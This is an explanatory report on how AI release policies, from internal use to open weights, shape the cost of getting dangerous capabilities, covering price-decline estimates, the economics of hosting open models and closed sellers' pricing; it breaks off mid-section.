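# How release policy affects access to dangerous AI capabilities: open weights, licensing and regulated access

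## Ways of releasing a model, and what access costs

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights by running an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusting them a little each time the model predicts the text badly. After training, a much simpler program uses the weights to produce a reply to whatever a user types. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model and alter it by training it further.

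A developer with a finished model has to decide who may use it and in what form. It can keep the model for its own staff, offer it to customers whose identity it has checked, sell access to anyone with a credit card, or publish the weights for download. The developer's decision and any government limits on it make up the model's release policy, which affects what users pay, how long they wait and whether they get the model at all. Release policy matters most when a model could help someone do serious harm.

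### Why copies are cheap and originals are not

Most people use models through hosted access. The model runs on someone else's server, and people reach it through an app or have their software send requests through a programming interface (API), without ever handling the weights. The company that runs the server usually charges by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, with a higher rate for tokens the model returns than for tokens the user sends. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists early 2025 prices of $30 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $1.10 for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download.

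Copying a model's weights is trivial, and it provides the result of training without the work. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 405 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external disk and takes about an hour to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Creating them means repeating the adjustment described above on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

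Estimates of the creation cost vary. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses figures from the research institute Epoch AI, which put the training run at $50,000 for GPT-2 (2019), $2.1 million for GPT-3 (2020) and $41 million for GPT-4 (2023). *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) gives about $4.6 million for GPT-3 and more than $100 million for GPT-4. Part of the gap probably comes from what each figure counts, since Epoch AI's cost modelling covers hardware and energy for the final run but leaves out staff and failed attempts. Both sets of estimates show costs rising. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the cost of a final run at the frontier has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and training programmes for the leading models of 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

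Training is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once per model, however many people use it. The marginal cost is the cost of serving one more unit of use. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) excludes the purchase price of hardware from marginal cost, on the ground that an owner who has already paid for a machine should ignore that expense when deciding whether to run it. With a fixed cost F, a marginal cost c and Q units sold, the average cost of a unit is F/Q + c. Suppose a model costs $300 million to train and $1 per million tokens to serve, and its developer sells 100 trillion tokens. Training then adds $3 to the cost of every million tokens, so the developer must charge $4 per million to break even. A rival that gets the same weights for free needs to charge only $1 per million, plus enough to cover its spending on machines.

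### From internal use to open weights

In *Structured Access*, Toby Shevlane (2022) notes that a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that does work. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Shevlane calls this structured access, and it needs two sorts of control: rules on who uses the model and for what, and barriers that stop users from rebuilding or modifying the model to escape those rules.

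*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023) sorts release options into six levels, based on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022. From most closed to most open, they are fully closed, staged release, hosted access in an app, access through an API, downloadable weights, and fully open, where the developer also publishes training data and code. Gating, or selecting who can use the model, is a separate choice that a developer can add to a hosted model or a download. The table regroups Solaiman's levels by what a developer can still do once other people are using the model.

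| Form of release | Monitor use | Refuse a user or a request | Update safeguards | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regulated access (hosted, checked users) | Yes, with known identities | Yes, before and during use | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |
| General hosted access | Yes, often without firm identities | Yes, by filters and closed accounts | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |
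| Gated download | No | Only when someone applies | Only if recipients install the new version | No |
| Open weights | No | No | Only if users choose the new version | No |

OpenAI's early handling of GPT-3 shows how a developer can control the use of a model it hosts. As Shevlane describes it, the company sorted uses into those it considered generally safe (such as extracting keywords), those it banned (such as spam) and those it judged case by case (such as writing social media posts). It could also monitor traffic, block customers who broke the rules and change the rules later, and none of these controls required the model itself to distinguish good purposes from bad ones.

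Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at the point where weights become public. The table suggests that much of the loss comes earlier, once any outsider has a copy. Recipients of a gated download can pass the file on, and Solaiman judges such gates unreliable as a technical mechanism, though still a barrier. Weights can also leak during a staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step. Solaiman cites Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. In 2022 the company planned to offer hosted access first and the weights later, but the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted release.

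Developers have also tried to publish part of a model. Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they released the weights without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Shevlane doesn't consider this a solution, because users either couldn't generate text at all or found a substitute for the missing code online and had full use of the model. He is equally critical of the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI published four sizes of the model over nine months, smallest first. The smaller versions were worse at disinformation because they were less capable in general. Staging does give developers time to watch for misuse before the next release.

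Some control over a model remains after an open release, but it passes from the developer to others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) names the websites that distribute models and the companies that run them as the main remaining places for identity checks and monitoring. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) think that removing a model from a site such as Hugging Face would stop many casual misusers, but not a motivated person who can find another copy.

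The same controls also give a developer power over users who mean no harm. Solaiman treats the concentration of power in a few large companies as one of the most prominent arguments for wider access. Solaiman and colleagues also point out that a local copy stays the same for as long as its owner wants. Shevlane argues that publishing weights gives each user a freedom but no say over what other users do, and that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules instead of the developer. This is a fair answer to the claim that open weights make decisions about AI more democratic, but it does little to help a laboratory whose provider has closed its account.

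### Two meanings of "licence"

A government licence is official permission to train, release, export or use a certain model. Where the law requires one, a company that acts without it commits an offence. Licence terms, by contrast, are a private contract that a developer attaches to weights it publishes. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that standard licence terms for software, such as MIT, Apache and GPL, deal mainly with copyright and redistribution and do not restrict particular applications.

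Some developers add their own restrictions. Meta prohibited military use in the terms for its Llama models, which is one reason many specialists call them open-weight rather than open source. People allegedly used the models for Chinese military purposes anyway, and Özcan and colleagues take the case as a sign of how hard such terms are to enforce. The model works just as well for users who break the terms, and a developer that cannot see a breach will struggle to sue over it. Licence terms may well influence a company with assets and a reputation to protect, but someone already planning a crime has little reason to follow them.

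### What counts as a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could materially help someone cause severe harm. For example, a model might enable a small criminal group to shut down a hospital's computer systems when the group could not have done so alone, or bring a person without laboratory training within reach of starting a deadly outbreak. A model that only repeats what a search engine finds in a minute does not help materially. Many of these abilities also have good uses. The hospital's staff could use the same model to find and repair weaknesses in those systems before criminals exploit them.

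Developers often label a model's capabilities dangerous without proof. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct, since AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Developers therefore have to decide how to release a model while they are still unsure what it can do.

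Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, distinguish how capable a system may become from who may obtain a given capability and on what terms. Release policy affects access and its terms.

### The full cost of getting a capability

A model's posted price is a poor guide to what it takes to use it, since even a free download may need expensive hardware. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish availability, which release determines, from access, which also depends on resources, technical usability and how useful the system is for the person's purpose. They calculated that running DeepSeek v3 on one's own machines at early 2025 hardware prices took eight graphics processors at about $32,000 each, or $256,000 before servers and electricity. The same money would have bought some 230 billion output tokens from a host charging $1.10 per million. Some small models, by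 contrast, run on a personal computer.

In drug policy, Mark Moore's *Policies To Achieve Discrimination on the Effective Price of Heroin* (1973) defines an effective price for this wider notion of cost. It combines the dollar price with the amount of pure heroin in the product, the toxicity of what dealers mix into it, the time a buyer needs to find it, and the threat of arrest or of becoming a victim of crime. The effective price can be higher for a new user than for an experienced one on the same street, because the new user does not know whom to ask unless the experienced user acts as a broker.

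For AI models the corresponding sum, the full cost, is:

full cost = (price × quantity) + equipment + skill + time + checks + (probability of being caught × penalty)

Quantity here means the tokens needed to get a usable result, so a filter that spoils half of a user's attempts roughly doubles that term. Skill covers learning or hired help. Checks cover whatever it takes to pass an inspection of identity or purpose, or to get round one. The sum is a simplification, since money can replace skill and some users pay no attention to a penalty. (In data-centre accounting, "full cost" has a narrower sense: running cost plus the write-off of hardware.)

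An invented case shows how the terms can change independently. A hosted model costs $10 per million tokens. A hospital's security team, an independent researcher and an extortionist each need 20 million tokens and $100 worth of time, and none needs extra equipment or skill. The extortionist at first also runs a 1% risk of a $40,000 penalty. The developer then requires proof of a professional purpose but keeps the price the same. The hospital's existing contract serves as proof. The researcher has no employer to vouch for her, so she spends $2,000 worth of time getting references. The extortionist buys a verified account from a broker for $3,000, and his risk of the penalty rises to 5%.

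| | Hospital team | Independent researcher | Extortionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, before and after | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Time, before and after | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Expected penalty before | $0 | $0 | $400 |
| **Full cost before** | **$300** | **$300** | **$700** |
| Cost of the new check | $0 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Expected penalty after | $0 | $0 | $2,000 |
| **Full cost after** | **$300** | **$2,300** | **$5,300** |

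The researcher's column illustrates a drawback that Moore (1990), in *An Analytic View of Drug Control Policies*, the text of a 1978 speech, saw in every attempt to make drugs expensive, inconvenient and risky. Such measures are crude and also burden users who were never the problem. Moore thought the burden was worth bearing only if the policy kept enough people out of heavy use, and he admitted that his evidence for heroin was not entirely persuasive. Part of that evidence was that hardly anyone actively searches for a first dose, so a modest obstacle might be enough, whereas an extortionist with a plan has more reason to search.

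The check's value depends on what he finds. If another model without a check does the job for a full cost of $900, he will use it, and the new rule will have cost him $200 instead of $4,600. The researcher could also switch if the other model suits her work.

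## How fast the price of a given capability falls, and why

A substitute that costs $900 this year will probably cost less next year. The faster that price falls, the sooner a check or restriction on one model stops making harm more expensive. Estimates of the annual price decline in the mid-2020s range from 7% to more than 90%, largely because researchers have measured different things.

### Three ways to measure the fall

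The simplest way to measure how fast prices fall is to track each model's posted price from month to month and average the changes. Economists call the result a matched-model index. A new model enters the index only in its second month on sale, when there is an earlier price to compare with.

For a hedonic index, researchers estimate by regression how price varies with quality, then calculate how the price changes over time at constant quality. For a cheapest-model series, they choose a test score and find the lowest price of any model that reaches it at each date.

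An invented market with three models shows how far the methods can diverge. Prices are per million tokens.

| Model | Capability level | Price in January | Price in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $5 | $5 |
| B | 2 | $10 | $10 |
| C | 3 | Not yet on sale | $5 |

The matched-model index does not change, because A and B cost the same as before and C has no January price. But the price of reaching level 2 has fallen 50%, from $10 to $5, while the price of reaching level 1 is still $5.

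The hedonic index uses the equation

log(price) = a + b × capability + month effect

A hedonic index fitted to the five prices in the table falls by 17%. The fall is smaller than 50% because the index includes every model on sale, even those a well-informed buyer would ignore. A and B still count at their old prices, although C now beats both.

### From 7% to 92% a year

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares matched-model and hedonic price indices for text and code models sold through APIs between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices, mostly from archived web pages, for 3,208 models, and combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one capability scale. The matched-model index fell by about 7% a year and the hedonic index by about 40% (0.07 and 0.51 in natural logarithms).

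Sellers barely changed the prices of existing models, and the average price of the models on sale rose slightly. The entire quality-adjusted fall in price came from new models that could do more for similar money. Half of that fall occurred in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano entered the data. The hedonic index did not fall from January to July 2026.

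The figure of 0.51 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89. It may also be affected by models scoring too well on benchmarks whose questions they saw in training. Ten benchmarks link the capability scale over time. Nine of them could be tested for this problem, and Zhu found signs consistent with it in six. Dropping those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged but lowered the rate to 0.34, with an interval that includes zero. The rate could change this much because the index depends on the distances between models as well as their order.

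Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole tests instead of tokens. This matters because a newer model may cost less per token but produce many more tokens before it answers. For April 2024 to November 2025, they multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price. Their main analysis kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. At a constant score, the cost fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and about 12-fold a year on a mock mathematics competition. They summarise the range as 5 to 10 times a year. They also estimated a 5-fold fall for software repairs, but had only 13 data points, too few to rule out a rise in cost.

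The averages cover a wide range of rates. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of science scores but only 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written with Luke Emberson for Epoch AI, gives the fastest of the recent headline rates. It applies the cheapest-model method to five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games since 2023, and finds that the cost of reaching a given score falls by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives an extreme example. In early 2025, reaching a certain score on GPQA Diamond with an OpenAI reasoning model cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop calculated from unrounded prices.

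Earlier estimates from Epoch AI varied even more widely, with the price per token falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark score.

| Series | What $100 of use costs a year later |
|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models, per token | $93 |
| Zhu, hedonic index, per token | $60 |
| Zhu, cheapest model above median capability, per token | $63 |
| Zhu, cheapest model in the top quarter of capability, per token | $43 |
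| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest science scores, per test | $59 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, headline range, per test | $10 to $20 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, highest science scores, per test | $3 |
| Roodman, cheapest route to a score, per test | $8 |

The choice of method explains only part of the disagreement, because prices in Zhu's two cheapest-model rows, which use the capability levels of January 2025 as thresholds, fall far more slowly than Roodman's. One likely reason is the choice of score, since Zhu's rate above the median is close to the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for low scores. Zhu also required general capability across many benchmarks, while Roodman required a score on one, and the months in 2026 when prices did not fall make up a larger part of Zhu's shorter period.

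Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task, and withdrew a claim about it made in the first version of the paper. The estimates used token counts measured once, in the summer of 2026, and applied them to earlier months. Every resulting interval includes zero. The data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's cost frontier, so they can neither confirm nor refute the 13-fold figure. The evidence that the cost of reaching particular test scores has fallen rapidly seems strong, but the evidence for any one rate is weaker.

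### The cheapest adequate model matters most for misuse

Someone planning to cause harm needs only one model that is good enough for the job. If C can do it for $5, B's higher price of $10 offers no protection. A government that relied on the matched-model index would see no change in the invented market and miss that the price at level 2 had halved. Of the three measures, the cheapest-model series is therefore the best starting point for judging misuse.

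The Epoch report acknowledges that real users save less because they do not keep switching to the cheapest model, according to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware. This limit is less serious for misuse than for ordinary business, because an extortionist preparing a single attack has to choose a model only once, while a company may have staff and software that depend on its current provider.

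A hosted model that reaches the required score for a fraction of a cent may still be useless to a criminal, because it refuses his request or the developer closes his account. The published price series don't account for safeguards, so they probably understate what a criminal has to pay at any given date. His price could also stay level for a year while ordinary prices fall, then drop suddenly when someone publishes a capable model without effective safeguards.

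Tokens may also be a small part of the full cost. After the developer introduced its check, the extortionist in the earlier example spent $5,300, of which $200 went on tokens. A 13-fold fall in token prices would save him about $185. Someone who uses a model on a large scale would save much more. Probing 10,000 company networks at $10 each costs $100,000, and would cost less than $8,000 after the same fall. Cheaper tokens therefore make more difference to attacks that software can repeat than to a project limited by laboratory skill or materials.

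### Hardware, algorithms, smaller models and competition

The cost of a task is the product of four quantities:

cost per task = tokens per task × operations per token × hardware cost per operation × markup

An operation is one step of arithmetic, and the markup is the ratio of the price to the hardware cost. Better chips reduce the hardware cost per operation. More efficient algorithms reduce the operations per token or the number of tokens a model needs. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, uses only some of its weights for each token.

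Developers also replace large models with smaller ones, which need fewer operations per token. A small model trained from scratch on ordinary text may be too weak for the task, so a developer can train it on a larger model's answers instead. This is called distillation, and it gives the small model, which is much cheaper to run, some of the large model's abilities. The developer first has to pay for the large model, or at least get enough of its output.

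Competition lowers the markup a developer can charge. The only developer offering a capability can price it well above cost until a rival catches up. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* describes a six-week period in which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices. Latent Space (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% at the end of July 2026 and linked its price cuts to more efficient systems. Competition and lower costs may both contribute to a cut like this, and it is impossible to tell from the price alone how much each contributed.

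Gundlach and colleagues try to separate the causes by using open-weight models as a benchmark for competitive prices, since competition among hosts should keep their prices close to the cost of computing. They estimate the price trend for open-weight models alone, divide it by the fall in hardware costs, which they take to be 30% a year, and attribute the remainder to algorithms. To estimate the effect of competition, they divide the trend for closed models by the trend for open ones. The table shows a similar calculation using the trends they publish for all models.

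| Annual reduction factor | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Competition (all models ÷ open-weight) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms (open-weight ÷ hardware) | 3.2 | 3.3 |

On these figures, algorithms contribute most, at roughly 3-fold a year, but this result is fragile. The 90% interval for the open-weight trend on science questions runs from 2.2 to 9.6. The result also depends on counting only the models with the best combinations of price and score. Across all open-weight models, the cost of the science test at a constant score fell just 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the assumed gain from hardware and so leaves no gain to attribute to algorithms.

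This calculation also attributes to algorithms whatever hardware does not explain, so any error in the hardware estimate distorts the estimate for algorithms. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had grown 4.6-fold over a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Running a model depends on memory and communication between chips as well as on arithmetic. The finding therefore suggests that a hardware index that counts only arithmetic may credit algorithms with gains that came from better machines.

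Gundlach and colleagues include distillation under algorithms and suggest that it may help explain why costs fall fastest at high scores, but they do not measure its effect separately. This gap matters for release policy because a developer has some control over who can collect its model's answers and use them for training, but can do little about better chips.

The causes of falling prices also differ in how long their effects last. A company can withdraw a discount, but better chips and smaller models remain available after a price war ends. Zhu warns that subsidised and strategic pricing may keep list prices far from cost. Someone who runs downloaded weights benefits from better hardware and algorithms even if every hosted service raises its prices.

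### Why the newest capability can become dearer

The cost of reaching an old score fell, but the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year on the three benchmarks Gundlach and colleagues examined. Both can happen at once. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a small gain in performance takes a hundred times as much computing, the best result costs ten times more. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per test.

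Part of the increase in cost per task comes from harder tasks, which often require more steps. Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, makes new tasks possible largely because the model learns to use longer outputs productively. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also attributes the increase to longer tasks. It estimates that leading models complete tasks at the limit of their abilities, where they succeed half the time, for about 3% of what a human would cost. A task that is expensive by AI standards can therefore still be cheap for anyone who would otherwise have to hire an expert.

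A new model can cost more than its predecessor on the same test. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on a general index of AI ability, against $3.14 for its predecessor, mainly because its answers and reasoning cost more. Buyers who can accept a slightly less capable model often pay far less. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Claude Fable 5 at about a third of the cost. Luna, another OpenAI model, scored eight points below Sol at a fifth of Sol's cost, before OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%.

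A high initial price for a dangerous capability could give defenders some time, because a small criminal group may be unable to afford the first model that can do the job. It would hardly delay a well-funded state, and the time gained may be short. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of a given score falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, and by 32% a quarter two years later. At the initial rate, a $1,000 task costs about $116 after six months. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors arrive, but Pplware notes that the report does not test this explanation.

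### Whether large developers meet a danger first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, considers the cost of training a model rather than using one. It describes two effects of cheaper and more efficient computing. The access effect is that more people and organisations can afford to train a model of a given performance. The performance effect is that each of them can train a better model with the same budget.

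If training a model to a certain level of performance costs $100 million this year and efficiency doubles by next year, a company with $50 million can then reach that level. This is the access effect. A company that still has $100 million can then train a model that would have cost $200 million a year earlier, which is the performance effect. The smaller company can therefore match last year's best model, but the larger one can still train a better one.

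Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest investors in computing will tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. They therefore want these developers to test their models for emerging risks, share what they learn and release models responsibly. They think governments should use the time before dangerous capabilities become widely available to build defences or intervene in the spread of the worst ones.

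Prices and scores fit the argument reasonably well. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models in November 2025, open-weight models offered most of the best deals at low and medium cost, while closed models mostly held the highest scores. The conclusion depends on the largest developers continuing to outspend everyone else and on efficient methods spreading to them. A smaller laboratory could get ahead if it found a much better training method and kept it secret.

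It also assumes that danger increases with general performance. This is plausible for cyberattacks, which use the same programming skills that developers work hardest to improve. It is less plausible for specialised biological models, which might be dangerous in one respect and unimpressive in every other. There would then be no reason to expect the largest general-purpose developer to encounter the problem first.

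A developer may not know that its model has a dangerous capability. Epoch AI agrees that paying for more computing when a model is used is often more efficient than training it further, for tasks that the extra computing lets it solve. An outsider who spends $10,000 on an attempt may get a result that the developer's testers missed with a budget of $100. The argument from size shows who is likely to have a dangerous model first, but defenders get a head start only if that developer searches hard enough to find the danger.

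### Pricing a dangerous task directly

The main price series use general benchmarks, such as science questions, mathematics, programming and chess puzzles. None includes a separate price for dangerous tasks, so applying a 13-fold annual fall to network intrusions or pathogen design is guesswork. Developers may train models specifically for well-known tests, which would make the price of a given test score fall faster than the price of useful work. An attack may also require a long series of correct actions, where one mistake can undo everything before it.

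A better measure would start from a realistic exercise, for example the simulated 32-step network attack that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses to test models. Tokens and money per attempt would not be enough, because models fail at different rates. If attempts are independent, the expected cost of one success is:

cost per success = (tokens per attempt × price per token) / probability of success

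Suppose an older model uses 50 million tokens per attempt at $4 per million and succeeds one time in ten. Each attempt costs $200, and each success costs $2,000 on average. A newer model at the same price per token uses 100 million tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. The cost per attempt rises to $400, but the average cost per success falls to $800.

On a real network, the newer model would give the attacker an advantage beyond the $1,200 difference, because each failure gives defenders a chance to notice him. He can expect nine failures before a success with the older model, but only one with the newer model.

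## How open weights push prices towards the cost of computing

The price per token in these calculations depends partly on who may sell the model. Only the developer of a closed model, or a partner it has chosen, can sell access to it, whereas any company with suitable machines can host an open one. Hosts of an open model can therefore compete on price, and since they have no training costs to recover, the price can fall until it barely covers the cost of running the machines.

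### What a host has to charge

A host that rents its machines can work out its break-even price from the rent and the number of tokens it sells:

cost per million tokens = hourly rent / millions of tokens sold per hour

Suppose a server rents for $20 an hour and produces 5,000 tokens a second. That is 18 million tokens an hour, so each million costs the host $1.11. If customers use only half the server's capacity, the host sells 9 million tokens an hour and each million costs $2.22. Software that doubles the server's speed brings the cost back to $1.11. Hosts therefore compete largely by writing faster software and keeping their machines busy.

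If a host charges $3 when its cost is $1.11, a rival can charge $2.50, and another can charge $2. Hosts stop undercutting each other when the price just covers the rent, the staff and an ordinary return on investment. A host with idle machines may charge even less for a while, because it owes the rent anyway and any revenue beyond the cost of the extra electricity helps to pay it.

Competition among hosts pushes the price of using an open model towards the market price of computing, which includes the profits of chipmakers and data-centre owners. It does not lower the rent that hosts pay for servers. If a chip shortage doubles that rent to $40 an hour, every host's cost doubles too.

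### How close prices come to cost

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied this competition on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests from customers' software to hundreds of models. They collected prices and token counts from the site and checked some of their findings against company-level records from Microsoft Azure. The number of hosts that had appeared on OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mostly because new companies started serving open models.

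Hosts changed the price of an open model in 10.5% of weekly observations, weighted by use, compared with 0.9% for closed models. Most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale. Cloud companies that sold the same closed model charged almost the same price, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to the companies' contracts with the developer.

But many open models had little competition among hosts. In late 2025, 137 had only one host and 14 had at least ten. Prices for the same open model also varied between hosts more than Demirer and colleagues expected. Faster hosts tended to charge more, which explains part of the variation. Some hosts may also save money by limiting how much text the model can take in or by storing the weights less precisely. The study has no data on what hosts spend, so the claim that prices are close to cost is based on the number of competitors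 and the low prices of open models.

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 open and closed models using a regression that predicts the logarithm of the price per input token from a model's score on a general index of ability, whether it is open, and other features. The coefficient on being open ranged from −1.91 to −2.46, depending on what else the regression included, so an open model cost between 9% and 15% as much as a closed model with the same score (e^−2.46 and e^−1.91). Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis also report a price gap of about 90% in their 2026 article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

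Factors other than the closed seller's profit may explain part of the gap. A closed model may be larger and cost more to run, but outsiders usually can't check because its developer keeps the size secret. It may also be better in ways the index doesn't measure. Prices per token also don't reflect how many tokens each model needs for a task.

### How buyers respond to lower prices

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity sold when the price rises by 1%. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at −1.08 to −1.11 for hosts of open models. At −1.11, a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens, so its revenue hardly changes.

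These estimates come from comparing hosts of the same model. A customer who switches hosts adds to the new host's sales but not to total use, so the elasticity of the whole market must be smaller. Demirer and colleagues conclude that, in the short run, price cuts are unlikely to cause a Jevons paradox, in which people spend more on a resource overall because it has become cheaper to use.

An elasticity so close to one is hard to square with prices near cost. By the standard formula, a seller maximises its profit at

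price = marginal cost × e / (e − 1)

where e is the elasticity without its minus sign. With e at 1.11, the best price is about ten times marginal cost. If customers saw the hosts of a model as interchangeable, a host that charged more than its rivals would lose nearly all its business and e would be very large. Customers probably take longer to switch than a study of day-to-day changes can capture. OpenRouter's own software also chooses the host for many requests, partly by price, so the estimate may reflect its settings as well as customers' preferences.

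Over a longer period, use has grown much more. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, estimates that OpenRouter handled 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 and 58 trillion in July 2026. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, nearly doubled its quarterly revenue between April 2025 and April 2026, from $44 billion to $82 billion. Taboga calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which lower costs lead to greater total use. However, models also improved and companies found more uses for them in those months, so demand would probably have grown a lot even at constant prices.

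### Why closed models keep customers

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, asked why anyone still pays the higher price. They combined OpenRouter data, which cover just under 1% of spending on hosted models, with test scores and user ratings. Closed models accounted for about 80% of tokens and more than 95% of revenue. They cost six times as much as open models on average, although open models scored about 90% as well. (Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, gives average prices of $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens for May to September 2025, which is a ratio of eight.)

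Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that cost more and scored worse than at least one open model. They calculated that moving customers from each of these to a better open model would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Applied to an estimated market of $35.1 billion, this gives unrealised savings of $24.8 billion for 2025. Other ways of scaling up the result give $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

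The $24.8 billion is best read as an estimate of what customers pay for things other than test scores. It leaves out the cost of switching, which can be significant, as Nagle told Eastwood. It also depends on the rest of the market resembling OpenRouter, whose customers Nagle considers unusually willing to try open models.

Much of what customers pay for is the service around the model. Taboga lists the software that runs a model through a long task, connections to search and other tools, reliable servers, and guarantees about security and data handling. A bank or hospital may also need a supplier it can hold liable, which a downloaded model doesn't provide. Companies also develop prompts, permissions and internal tests that suit a particular model. Nagle accepts switching costs and concerns about regulation as good reasons to stay with a closed model, but not the fear that using an open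 model makes private data public, since a company can run the model on its own servers.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that nearly all of its early use replaced use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while use of rival models hardly changed. On Azure, most companies that used several models sent more than 90% of their tokens to one of them. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, finds that customers tend to use closed models for high-value work and open models for cheap, high-volume work.

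But the open models' share has been unstable. In Demirer and colleagues' weekly data, it rose from about 25% of tokens in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December after xAI released a popular closed model for programming. Nagle and Yue's figure for the middle of that year, about 20%, is much lower, perhaps because they counted models differently. The open share seems to have risen sharply in 2026. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, Chinese developers, most of which publish their weights, accounted for more than 45% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens by April. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that Chinese open models held the top five places.

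Taboga's estimates show the change from the other side. They cover the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens on OpenRouter (trillions) | Closed models of the four US developers (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The other 77% in July 2026 includes closed models from other companies, so it overstates the open share. The four developers still sold almost 40 times as many tokens as in January 2025. If their tokens still cost six times as much as everyone else's, their 23% of tokens would bring in about 64% of the revenue. Even so, the fall in their share suggests that many customers will switch when the saving is large enough. Taboga mentions Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek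 and saved several million dollars.

### How a closed seller responds

If a closed seller cut all its prices to compete with an open rival, it would earn less from customers who would have stayed anyway. In *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) work out a better response, in which the seller offers a menu of token budgets and users sort themselves by choosing one. In their model, users want help with many different tasks, and the seller can't see what each task is worth to them. Under certain assumptions about how tokens produce useful work, a single number sums up how much a user wants from the language model overall, so the seller doesn't need to know the tasks.

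Each plan limits what the seller can charge for the others. If a small plan offers too much for its price, heavy users will buy it instead of the large one.

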